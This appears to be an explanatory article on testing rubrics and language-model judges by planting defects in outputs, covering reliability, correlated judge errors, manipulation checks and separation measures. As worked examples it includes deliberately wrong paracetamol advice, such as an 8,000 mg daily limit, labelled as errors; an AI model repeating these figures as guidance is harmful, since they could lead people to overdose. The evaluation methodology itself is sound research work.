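# Testing Evaluation Rubrics for Language Model Outputs with Deliberately Degraded Answers

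## What does it mean to test a rubric with deliberately bad outputs?

In language model evaluation, a rubric is a written set of criteria for scoring an output, each scored separately using points or levels. Developers use rubrics to grade medical answers, summaries, research reports and other work that has no answer key. The judge, a person or very often another language model, applies the rubric by reading the output alongside the criteria and giving a verdict on each. The score depends on both the rubric and the judge, so together they form a single measuring instrument.

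A rubric is useful only if better outputs score higher. One way to check this is to make an output worse on purpose and see whether its score falls.

Suppose an adult asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to take for a headache. The base output is a sound answer. It gives 500 to 1,000 mg every four to six hours, with no more than 4,000 mg in 24 hours, and warns that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, so taking both can lead to an overdose. A tester then writes two degraded outputs, each with a planted defect. One raises the daily limit to 8,000 mg and changes nothing else, and the other keeps the figures but omits the warning about cold remedies. Suppose the rubric gives five points for a correct dose and limit, three for the warning and two for plain language. The base output should score 10, the answer with the wrong limit 5, and the answer without the warning 7. The separation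 is the difference between the base score and a degraded score.

If all three answers score 10, something is wrong, but the total does not show what. The rubric may be too loose, since any figure satisfies a criterion that reads "gives dosing information", or the criterion may be fine and the judge never checked the number. In practice, it is hard to separate the effect of the wording from that of the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a probe that is given only the text of a criterion, not the answer, and still predicts the judge's verdict better than chance. Nearly every answer meets certain criteria, and a probe could learn which ones, so this result is weaker evidence against the judge than it seems.

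### Reliability, validity and judges that agree

Measurement theory, which machine learning researchers have borrowed from the social sciences, distinguishes reliability from validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critique of language models as judges, explains the difference in terms of error. A reliable instrument has little random error, so it gives similar results when someone repeats the same procedure. A valid instrument has little systematic error, the kind that pushes scores away from what the instrument is supposed to measure. For example, a bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy every morning is reliable but not valid.

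A language model judge can get a high score for consistency by repeating the same mistakes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. They measured test-retest reliability, which is how well a judge agrees with itself when it scores the same items again. They also measured position bias by showing each pair of responses in both orders and calculating how far the win rate of the first-listed response was from one half. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but also position bias above 0.10. Qwen's position bias was 0.192, which means that one position won about 69 percent of the time, even though each response appeared in both.

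Agreement with human labels is better evidence, though the raw percentage flatters a judge, because two raters who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters actually agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of human comparisons between chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues found that 85 percent raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

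Some reliability statistics describe the answers being scored rather than the judge. KR-20, a statistic from educational testing, measures how strongly a set of yes-or-no items vary together. If the answers in a test set range from excellent to very bad, the items will vary together whoever does the scoring, and KR-20 will be high. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this argument and proposes computing KR-20 on the correct verdicts too, then comparing the result with the value for the judge's verdicts.

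The obvious next step is to use several judges and trust what they agree on. This works to the extent that the judges err independently, and they mostly don't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference answer for each item was the majority view of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A standard formula turns the average correlation between judges' errors, $\bar{\rho}$, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

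$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the answer is 2.18.

Better judges do not fix this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three strong models from three companies. Each picked the right response in 91 to 93 percent of pairs. But their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three amount to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still right 93 percent of the time, so it is fine to use them, but it is a mistake to treat the second and third matching verdicts as confirmation of the first.

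Part of the reason is that judges have gaps in their knowledge, and similar models have similar gaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it has learned the same error, which inflates the measured accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider. If every judge on a panel had wrongly learned that the limit for paracetamol is 8,000 mg, they would all pass the degraded answer.

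Judges can also apply their instructions correctly and still agree on the wrong thing, because they were given the wrong question. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) re-examined his own experiment, in which teams of three AI agents planned trips and one agent had the wrong destination in its instructions. When the agents could read each other's full outputs, the measured hallucination rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554, and Rodrigues took this for contamination, with one agent's error spreading to the others. But the judge had been told to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so it counted a planner as hallucinating for writing that the booking record lists Lisbon while the task says Barcelona, even though the planner had caught the error.

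Three judges from three vendors then re-scored the outputs. When they counted every mention of a wrong value, they found a rise of 0.20, most of the original effect, but when they counted only the values that an output asserted as its own, the change was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim. The new labels have no human validation yet, and some later runs with Claude judges showed a small increase, so the true effect may not be exactly zero. Either way, adding more judges to the original set-up would only have made the wrong conclusion look better supported.

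A useful check is whether the score changes when the quality in question changes and stays the same otherwise. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines two probabilities for this. $S$ is the probability that a judge keeps its verdict after a control edit, which leaves the relevant quality alone. $R$ is the probability that the judge changes its verdict after an edit that alters that quality. A judge that always returns the same verdict has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. Neither number limits the other, so years of work showing that judges withstand irrelevant changes leave $R$ unknown. Chen and colleagues think most of the literature is of this kind.

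They measured both for seven judges that decided whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. A typical edit changed "may improve performance in this basin" to a claim about all basins. With the judges' thresholds set so that $S$ was at least 0.90, the average $S$ was 0.945 and the average $R$ was 0.319. The judges were therefore stable under almost all irrelevant edits but responded to only about a third of the edits that mattered. Scoring the items twice or adding judges would not have revealed this.

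### Two meanings of discriminant validity

When researchers compare good outputs with deliberately worsened ones, they often call it a test of discriminant validity. The label is unfortunate because the term already had a rather different meaning.

Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of things it was meant to be distinct from. One of their examples is a set of ratings that schoolchildren gave each other in the 1930s. Ratings of courtesy correlated with ratings of honesty at 0.74, not far below the reliability of either rating, but with a word-association measure of courtesy at only 0.13. The ratings hardly measured courtesy as a separate trait. More likely, they reflected a general good or bad impression of each child, which psychologists call a halo effect.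 Campbell and Fiske's method checks whether measures of different things are too highly correlated, not whether a measure ranks good cases above bad ones.

Current work on language models uses both meanings of "discriminant validity". Chehbouni and colleagues use the original one. They worry about the discriminant validity of judges because judges conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance, so a score for one partly reflects the other. Lee, You and Dildine (2026), in *Assessing Pain Catastrophizing Through Free-Text Responses*, use the term for a difference between groups. They had 91 adults with chronic pain write for ten minutes about their worst flare-up, a good day, or anything at all. Four language models then rated each text for catastrophizing, a pattern of rumination and helplessness about pain. All four rated the flare-up texts higher, which Lee and colleagues report as discriminant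 validity. They use "divergent validity" for low correlations with measures of other things. The developers of PDSQI-9, a rubric for AI-written summaries of patient records, also use "discriminant validity" to mean that good summaries outscore bad ones.

The group comparison is better called known-groups validity, meaning evidence that a measure gives different scores to groups already known to differ. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the idea, without using the phrase, under the heading of group differences. Its example is a scale for attitudes toward the church, whose makers checked it by comparing church members with people who did not attend. They used churchgoing because it should go along with the attitude they wanted to measure.

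Planting defects even more closely resembles another method on the same list, in which the experimenter causes a change and checks whether the test detects it. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychologist Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery, while their scores on ordinary verbal tests held up. Porteus took this as a sign that the maze was the better measure of planning. Testing a rubric with degraded outputs applies the same method to text, by comparing the scores of an answer before and after the tester adds a chosen defect.

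The difference in names matters because an instrument can be valid in one sense but not in the other. Suppose the judge gives the paracetamol answer with the wrong limit zero for the dose, but also takes a point off for plain language, though the language has not changed. The total falls, as it should, so the rubric appears to have known-groups validity. Campbell and Fiske would object that the two criteria are not measuring two separate things. Recording the score on each criterion, as well as the total, can reveal this problem.

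### Why build the bad outputs instead of collecting them

An evaluator who plants a defect, such as changing 4,000 mg to 8,000 mg, knows which answer is worse without needing a panel to rank them. The evaluator could instead have people rank ordinary outputs and check whether the rubric reproduces their ranking, but human rankings are not very reliable. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, list the agreement among human assessors at WMT, the main annual comparison of machine translation systems. Between 2011 and 2014, kappa ranged from 0.26 to 0.40 between different assessors, and from 0.41 to 0.58 when the same assessor judged an item twice.

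This holds for blunt defects but less so for subtle ones. It takes judgment to decide whether a reworded claim now goes beyond its evidence, and Chen and colleagues point out that letting a model decide would amount to testing a model against itself. They had human annotators set the direction of each edit and required an agreement of 0.75. So the method saves the most human labour when the defects are crude. Even for fine edits, comparing two texts that differ by a phrase is probably easier than grading a whole answer from scratch.

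Planting defects also lets testers check how a rubric handles rare failures. A capable model might recommend a dangerous dose only once in many thousands of answers, so a sample of ordinary outputs may contain no errors serious enough to concern a hospital. A rubric could therefore perform well on that sample without being tested on the errors that matter most. Testers can avoid this by writing as many answers with dosing errors as they need.

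The tester can also say what caused a change in score, because a base output and its degraded version differ in one place. Answers from two different models differ in length, order, tone and content all at once, so when their scores differ, nobody can be sure which difference was responsible. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about testing people, preferring a retest after an experimental intervention to a retest after whatever happened to occur in between. The isolation is never quite perfect. Dropping the warning about cold remedies also makes the answer shorter, and a judge that favors long answers would take off points for that alone. A control edit that cuts the same number of words without losing anything of substance would show whether the missing warning or the shorter length lowered the score.

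### What a pass and a failure are worth

Failing such a test is stronger evidence against a rubric than passing is in its favor. Cronbach and Meehl write that finding no difference between church members and people who never attended would have seriously challenged the scale of attitudes toward the church. The difference that did appear was only what any passable scale would show. More generally, they hold that researchers can at most adopt an interpretation of a test, never prove it correct.

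Failing to penalise an obvious defect is strong evidence that a rubric is poor, but penalising one is only weak evidence that it is good. Suppose a good rubric penalises a doubled dose 99 times in 100, a poor one does so 80 times in 100, and the tester initially thinks the rubric is equally likely to be good or poor. One pass raises the probability that it is good from 50 to 55 percent, while one failure lowers it to about 5 percent. A subtler defect, which the good rubric catches 70 times in 100 and the poor one 20 times, gives stronger support for a rubric that passes. A pass then raises the probability to 78 percent, and a failure lowers it only to 27 percent. Repeated passes on easy defects also add less evidence than they would if the tests were independent, because testing twenty doubled doses is close to running one test twenty times.

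The pain study illustrates how little passing a test can establish. People who write about their worst flare-up produce gloomier texts than people who write about a good day, whether or not they catastrophize, so a model that rated only gloom would also have separated the groups. Other results in the study suggest that the models may have done this. The ratings from all four models correlated with the patients' negative feelings, at 0.29 to 0.41. Only Gemini's correlated with the patients' own reports of catastrophizing in the moment, and only at 0.22. Human raters agreed well with the models, which is some evidence for the ratings, but they read the same texts and could have been swayed by the same gloom.

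A failed test counts heavily against a measure only if the groups really differ in the way the test assumes. The established questionnaires in that study did not separate the writing groups, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires are less sensitive than the models. That conclusion seems premature. The patients filled in one questionnaire before they wrote anything, so it could not have registered the writing, and they filled in the other after holding a hand in ice-cold water for up to two minutes. Similarly, a rubric may fail a test because the degraded output is not actually worse, or is not worse in the intended way. Testers address this with a manipulation check, which means confirming the damage independently.

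Cronbach and Meehl were also suspicious of tests that separate known groups too well. They expected the groups' scores to overlap, and said that an intelligence test item correlating at 0.95 with schoolchildren's age would surely be suspect. Across a whole collection of degraded and unaltered answers, overlap is likewise appropriate, because an excellent answer with one small flaw may well deserve more points than a mediocre unaltered one. But each degraded answer should score lower than the answer it was made from.

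### An older use: screening translation raters

Before language models were used as graders, translation researchers planted defects in translations to test human raters. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk are cheap, but some click at random. In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) looked for ways to identify unreliable raters from the consistency of each rater's own scores, without comparing them to experts.

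The longer paper on crowd evaluation describes the full procedure. Each worker rates 100 translations per task on a slider. Ten of the machine translations appear a second time in damaged form, as "bad references", and ten others appear again unchanged, always at least 40 items away from the first showing. When workers are rating whether a translation conveys the right meaning, a program damages it by deleting a run of words, such as four from a sentence of nine to fifteen words. When they are rating fluency, the program copies two words from the sentence into another spot. An attentive worker's ratings should differ more between originals and damaged versions than between originals and exact repeats. Graham and colleagues tested this statistically for each worker and discarded all the work of anyone who failed. In their experiments, the share of tasks they kept ranged from 35 percent, for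 meaning in Spanish-to-English, to 73 percent, for meaning in English-to-Spanish.

The repeats in this design check reliability and the bad references check validity. Translation researchers were therefore measuring both properties that Chen and colleagues ask of judges years before anyone asked them of a language model. The design tested only the people answering the rating question, not the question itself. When a language model judge applies a rubric, either the judge or the rubric may be at fault.

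Later studies also used bad references. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) relied on them to identify unreliable crowd workers, and Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025), in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, used them to compare ratings of written and spoken translations. Only about a fifth of the workers in the 2025 study passed (42 of 225 for text and 48 of 242 for audio). Even those who passed had trouble with a finer distinction. For both text and audio, they ranked a human translation last of the ten "systems" they rated, when it ought to have come first.

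## How are the worse outputs made, and how is it checked that they are worse?

Graham and colleagues damaged translations with a program that only deleted or copied a few words. Testers of language model rubrics use similar programs, but they can also ask a language model to edit a sound answer or to write a bad one from scratch. These methods differ in how close the bad answer stays to the good one, and the closer it stays, the surer the tester can be about what lowered the score.

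### Edits made by rule

A program can make some edits without understanding the text. In the paracetamol answer, it could multiply the daily limit of 4,000 mg by ten to create an error, or delete the warning about cold remedies to create an omission. A good control for the error would rewrite the same figure as 4 g, without changing the dose. A judge that takes off points for any unusual-looking number would penalise both the error and the control.

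Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used rules of this kind to test judges that review AI agents working in hospital records. The record of an agent's run lists the data it looked up and the orders it placed. Ghafouri made 416 copies of correct runs, each with one fault. Some had a dose ten times too high or too low, some had the right number with the wrong unit, and some lacked the laboratory check that should come before an order. Another 60 copies had control edits, such as an extra zero after the decimal point of a reported number.

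Rule-based edits are easy to reproduce, and the tester knows exactly what changed. But the text around the edit may stop making sense. When an agent's final answer repeated a dose that had been edited, Ghafouri changed it there too, because a judge could otherwise catch the error by noticing that the two numbers differed.

The paracetamol answer has a subtler problem of this sort. The highest dose it gives, 1,000 mg every four hours, adds up to 6,000 mg a day, so a daily limit of 4,000 mg restricts the total but a limit of 8,000 mg has no effect. A judge with no medical knowledge could use arithmetic to see that the higher limit is odd. To test medical knowledge, the tester would also have to shorten the interval between doses, which makes the edit larger.

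### Edits written by a language model

Many mistakes can't be introduced with find-and-replace. A language model could rewrite the warning to say that cold remedies contain too little paracetamol to matter, which is false and dangerously reassuring. It could also remove the warning and edit the surrounding text to hide the gap.

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) built an early collection of edited answers. They had GPT-4 Turbo insert 22 kinds of defect into its own answers, such as a wrong name, a missing key fact, or a wrong final result after correct working. The collection has 2,400 edited answers, including 516 control edits.

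In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a more elaborate procedure for medical answers. For each answer, two models decide which of 13 error types could apply, since a dosing error, for example, makes sense only in an answer that discusses medication. Where they agree, a model writes one error into the answer and leaves the rest alone. One sample error is advice to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol for a mild headache, twice the highest single dose in the original answer. The error does not depend on the rubric's criteria, so a missed error can reveal a gap in the rubric.

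Because most of the text is unchanged, this method keeps style and content nearly constant. The tester still has to choose the defects, and *Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes them from a reusable list based on flaws in real answers. The main risk is that the editing model does more than the tester asked, or less.

When an answer must be based on supplied documents, the tester can make it worse by editing the documents instead of the answer. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) uses a language model to pick a value that appears in both the answer and its source passages, then change it everywhere in the passages. The answer now contradicts its sources, but its text is the same, so its length and style cannot explain a lower score.

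### Several levels of damage

Some testers make progressively worse versions of an answer, as *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) does to check automatic scoring methods. For an answer about paracetamol, the versions might give daily limits of 5,000, 8,000 and 40,000 mg. The tester can then check whether scores fall and whether they fall in the right order.

This works only if the levels are right. A dose of 40,000 mg, or eighty ordinary tablets, would do the most harm to anyone who took it, but it is also so absurd that almost any judge would notice it. A judge that penalises 40,000 mg and passes 5,000 mg may be responding to the harm or only to the strange number.

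Ghafouri used rules to assign each fault one of four levels of potential harm. A tenfold overdose is at the highest level, and a tenfold underdose is one level below. No clinician has reviewed those levels. *Beyond Scores* (2026), a study of how judges process errors in summaries, does not try to match its errors for severity and leaves human ratings of severity to later work.

### Bad answers written from scratch

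A tester can also instruct a model to answer badly. The developers of PDSQI-9, the rubric for summaries of patient records, called such instructions "Anti-Rules". Asked for a bad answer about paracetamol, a model might write: "Take two 1,000 mg tablets whenever the headache comes back. Paracetamol is very safe." This answer gives the wrong dose, omits the interval, the daily limit and the warning, and misleadingly calls paracetamol very safe. It should get a low total on any decent rubric. But the total would not show which defects the judge noticed, or whether the judge simply marked the answer down for being short.

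Another option is to use a weaker model and rely on its own mistakes. *Why Stop at One Error?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used both this method and planted errors for data science code. GPT-4o inserted bugs into working programs, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, wrote programs for the same kinds of task. The researchers then ran every program and dropped any that finished without crashing. This check is objective, but it catches only bugs that cause a crash, so a program that runs and prints the wrong average would count as undamaged.

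Prose can't be tested by running it, as code can, and a weaker model still gets some things right. A small model would probably give the correct dose of paracetamol, for example, because the dose is printed on every packet. Its answer might be worse only in its wording, or not worse at all, so scoring it as highly as a stronger model's answer would not be an error in the rubric.

### Edits that make an answer fail a chosen criterion

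The tester can also start from the rubric. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, do this to see whether making an answer worse under one rubric also lowers its score under another. They give a model an answer and the criteria it meets, then ask for the smallest change that would make the answer fail those criteria. If the criterion is "warns that cold remedies may contain paracetamol", the model would remove or weaken the warning.

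This ties the defect to a known criterion, so the tester knows where the answer should lose points. However, it mostly tests the judge. If the paracetamol rubric had no criterion about cold remedies, a tester using this method would have no reason to remove the warning and would not notice the gap in the rubric. Farrow and colleagues can find such gaps because they plant errors without consulting the rubric.

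Editing an answer to make it worse can also shorten it. Skalnes and colleagues told the editing model to keep the answer as close as possible to its original length, but answers edited to fail a single criterion still shrank to 92 percent of their original length on average, and those edited to fail a whole rubric shrank to between 42 and 62 percent. Part of any drop in score could therefore reflect a preference for longer answers.

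### Checking that the defect is there

A manipulation check has to establish that the planted defect is present, that it makes the output worse, and that nothing else has changed. In the work on summaries, the defect was sometimes missing because GPT-4o returned a short text unchanged when it contained nothing suitable to alter, such as a preposition to swap. The researchers therefore inspect 20 pairs for each type of error every time they generate a new set, and usually 19 or 20 are sound.

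When Doddapaneni and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to add specific errors to answers, it sometimes added a different error, or explained the right one without putting it in the answer. Students compared every edited answer with its original and labelled it valid, invalid or harmless. The researchers used the harmless edits as controls.

Farrow and colleagues have the editing model list its changes, and a program then tries to rebuild the edited answer from the original and that list. If the model reworded another sentence without listing it, the rebuilt answer will not match the edited one. A language model then checks that the error is present, that it could affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the answer still reads fluently. If an answer fails, they try once more before discarding it.

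### Checking that the defect makes the answer worse

Some harmless edits pass automated checks. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tests AI reviewers on research papers with planted errors. One of its authors examined 40 errors that had passed the automated checks and judged 33 to be valid, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous. Some of the altered claims were unsupported but not provably wrong, because nothing specific elsewhere in the paper contradicted them. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of research agents, also has annotators label each planted defect as valid, invalid or ambiguous.

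Harmless defects can make a good instrument look poor. Suppose a share $v$ of the planted defects are real, the instrument penalises a share $d$ of the real ones, and it wrongly penalises a share $f$ of the rest. The detection rate that the tester measures is then

$$m = vd + (1-v)f$$

If 82.5 percent of the defects are real, as in the audit of research papers, and the instrument penalises 10 percent of those that aren't, a measured detection rate of 60 percent means it catches about 71 percent of the real defects.

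A language model used as the checker can cause the opposite error, making the judge look better than it is. The checker will discard defects it fails to detect, and a judge built on a similar model would probably miss the same ones. The remaining defects would then be easier to detect than the original set. Chen and colleagues, who tested whether judges notice overstated scientific claims, guard against this by using separate model families to write, check and judge the edits.

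Chen and colleagues also have people judge each edit. Three annotators saw each pair of sentences without knowing which one had been edited, and said only whether the second claimed more than the evidence allowed. Most annotators judged that 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim did so. The least successful edits changed the tense or mood to turn one observation into a general rule, and only 26 of those 45 worked. The annotators largely agreed about these edits, which often did not make the claim any stronger.

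Experts can disagree about more consequential defects. Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the pairs made by Farrow and colleagues, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3 percent of the reviews, they said that the error would change diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2 percent of the pairs, but two people who each said yes at random 80.3 percent of the time would agree on about 68 percent. If the agreement figure refers to the same yes-or-no question, both reviewers said yes for only 76 of the 117 pairs.

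The review supports the claim that most of the errors matter, but it does not reliably show which ones do. Most of the disagreement concerned four types of error, including fabricated evidence and overconfidence, and agreement rises to 84 percent when they are excluded. The question the reviewers were asked probably contributed to the disagreement, because an invented study makes an answer worse even if the recommended treatment stays the same. The reviewers did agree that dosing errors mattered.

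### Checking that nothing else changed

Control edits need to be checked as carefully as planted defects, because an edit meant to be harmless may still change the meaning. Chen and colleagues had a model pad sentences with filler, and it chose phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim that was not in the evidence. Annotators thought that about two thirds of the first batch of 46 edits changed the strength or scope of the claim. Rewriting the instructions three times did not stop this. A program that rejected edits containing phrases from a fixed list reduced the share to 11 percent.

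The annotators still disagreed about edits that added a short description of something in the sentence. One annotator thought most of these edits changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. Chen and colleagues excluded both kinds of control edit that altered length and kept only 96 of their 190 control edits, which changed format, tone or word order.

Testing omissions requires a harmless cut of similar length for comparison. If the paracetamol answer ended with "I hope you feel better soon", that would be a good sentence to delete, but many answers have no sentence that is so clearly dispensable.

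Planting one defect can introduce another. Changing "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins" widens the claim and removes its caution, so Chen and colleagues reject edits that do both. In a tahini recipe, Yang, Zhang and colleagues replaced a correct warning that burnt sesame seeds taste bitter with a false statement that toasting the seeds removes their oils. The recipe gained an error but also lost a useful warning.

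A single edit can make an answer lose points on several criteria, even when the editing model is shown only one of them. When Skalnes and colleagues made answers fail one physician-written criterion at a time, at least one other criterion in the same rubric also failed in 53 percent of cases. The edit may have changed too much, or the criteria may overlap, and someone has to read the two answers to find out.

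Finally, the bad answers may carry a giveaway unrelated to quality. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of planted failures in AI agents, requires that a simple detector be unable to find the faults just from traces of how the researchers inserted them. Farrow and colleagues found a giveaway in MedHallu, an existing set of paired correct and false medical answers. Many of the correct answers came straight from research abstracts and used phrases like "our findings", which the false answers lacked, so a judge could have told them apart without knowing any medicine. The team removed 510 of the 1,000 pairs for this reason.

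### Checking the good answer

Testers often take more care over the bad answer than the good one. Doddapaneni and colleagues checked a quarter of their base answers and argued that their quality was not critical, because they only needed to know whether the score fell after the edit. This is reasonable if the part of the base answer being edited is correct. If the answer already gave a wrong daily limit, such as 8,000 mg, a model told to change the figure might correct it.

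Farrow and colleagues did not verify that their original answers were free of errors. When they ran a search-based fact checker on 380 pairs, it flagged unsupported claims in 55.3 percent of the originals. Nobody has established how many of those flags were right, so the true share of flawed originals could be much lower.

Ghafouri was stricter, and accepted a run as correct only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a more demanding program. The program was necessary because the benchmark's grader accepted all 38 runs from which Ghafouri had deleted a required laboratory check. The grader alone could not have kept runs with the same fault out of the supposedly correct set.

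### A contrast that proved weak

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared rubrics written by language models with rubrics written by physicians, partly by checking whether each rubric scored a good answer above a bad one. Dhole and Agichtein assumed the quality of both answers. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, each with its own physician-written criteria. Physicians wrote the good answers. To produce the bad ones, Dhole and Agichtein gave a model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, each question together with criteria from other questions chosen at random, and told it to satisfy those criteria.

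For the paracetamol question, a tester using this method might borrow criteria about resting and icing a sprained ankle. The tester hopes the model will write about ankles and leave out the dose. But the model might instead give the correct dose, limit and warning, then add a paragraph about ice, and that answer could still earn most of the ten points.

The physicians' answers, which served as the good ones, were not necessarily perfect either, as Dhole and Agichtein acknowledge in a footnote. These answers earned on average only 37 percent of the available points under the physician-written criteria. Physicians and language models also write differently, so the answers in each pair differed in more than quality.

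Skalnes and colleagues repeated the comparison on a sample of HealthBench questions, 92 of which had an answer by a physician. The physician-written rubrics scored that answer above the supposedly bad one only about 60 percent of the time. The other 40 percent includes ties. Still, if the answers really are good and bad, criteria that physicians wrote for a specific question should separate them more often than that.

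They also measured the damage directly by having eight models answer the questions twice, once in the ordinary way and once with unrelated criteria to satisfy. The table shows the share of physician-written criteria that each set of answers met, and how many criteria the ordinary answers met but the others did not.

| Model | Ordinary answer | With unrelated criteria | Met criteria lost |
|---|---|---|---|
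| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58% | 41% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 34% | 25% |
| QwQ-32B | 58% | 46% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 61% | 55% | 9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58% | 36% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 49% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 55% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 58% | 13% |

Apart from Grok 4.20, the larger models lost about 10 percent of the criteria they had met, and the smaller ones lost somewhat more than 20 percent. GPT-5's "bad" answers met as many criteria as Qwen's ordinary ones. Even these losses may overstate the effect of the unrelated criteria, because the prompt for the bad answers, unlike the ordinary prompt, also asked the model to be concise.

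Asking a capable model to satisfy unrelated criteria is an unreliable way to get a bad answer, because the model can probably satisfy them and still answer the question. Asking for specific failures works better. When Skalnes and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra edit its answers to fail every criterion in a model-written rubric, the edited answers no longer met 55 to 70 percent of the physician-written criteria that the originals had met, although they were also less than half as long.

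The weak contrast makes Dhole and Agichtein's comparison of rubrics hard to interpret. If a model-written rubric doesn't give the physician's answer a higher score, the rubric may be bad, or the two answers may be similar in quality. Scoring the physicians' answers first and dropping the poor ones would have given more assurance that the supposedly better answers were good. To ensure that the worse answers are worse, the tester can have the same model write both an ordinary answer and a degraded one, and keep only the pairs in which independent reviewers find the degraded answer clearly worse.

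## How is the separation between quality levels measured?

After confirming that the degraded outputs are worse, the tester scores them alongside the base outputs and summarises the result in one or two numbers. The same scores can look perfect by one measure and mediocre by another. The five invented pairs below, scored from 0 to 1, illustrate this.

| Pair | Base output | Degraded output | Drop |
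|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

### The average drop

The base outputs average 0.76 and the degraded outputs 0.52, so the mean difference is 0.24. The mean difference is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how evenly the drop is spread across answers. It would still be 0.24 if two of the five answers had lost 0.6 each and the other three nothing, even though the instrument would have missed three of the five defects.

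The mean difference also doesn't show whether 0.24 is large compared with the usual variation in scores. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, divides it by a standard deviation $s$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{base}} - \bar{x}_{\text{degraded}}}{s}$$

Two choices of $s$ are common. The ordinary version uses the spread of scores within each group, here 0.158, which gives $d = 1.5$ and reflects how much the two groups overlap. The paired version uses the spread of the five drops, here 0.089, which gives $d = 2.7$ and reflects how consistent the drop is.

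A paired $d$ is easy to mistake for an ordinary $d$. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) plants faults in rubrics instead of outputs, and reports a paired $d$ of −2.83 on a measure of content validity for rubrics altered to be easy to game. If that were an ordinary $d$ and the scores were normally distributed, a damaged rubric would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 2 percent of the time. The paper reports that this happens 13 percent of the time.

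### Counting the pairs that fall

Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the degraded output scores lower than its base output. In the example, it is 100 percent. The measure does not depend on the size of the drop, so a drop of 0.01 counts as much as a drop of 0.3.

Paired accuracy also depends on how the tester counts ties. Suppose the degraded answer scores lower in 50 pairs out of 100, higher in 10 and the same in 40. Paired accuracy is 50 percent if ties count as failures, 70 percent if they count as half a success, and 83 percent if the tester drops them. Counting ties as failures seems the most sensible rule for testing a rubric, because a tie means that the defect did not lower the score. The advantage of half credit is that random scoring gives about 50 percent. Whichever rule the tester uses, the report should include the number of ties.

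Ties can outnumber all other outcomes. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67 percent of pairs tied. When shown both responses from a tied pair and asked which was better, it nearly always chose one, and it was right 78.5 percent of the time. If the rubric will be used to score answers one at a time, these ties still count as failures to separate the answers, even though the judge can often tell them apart in a direct comparison.

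Dropping ties can make a judge look much better than it is. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models decide which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. The models tied on roughly 24 to 45 percent of pairs, yet every model was right more than 85 percent of the time on the rest. In about three quarters of the ties, the model gave contradictory answers when the passages were swapped, despite reporting more than 95 percent confidence both times.

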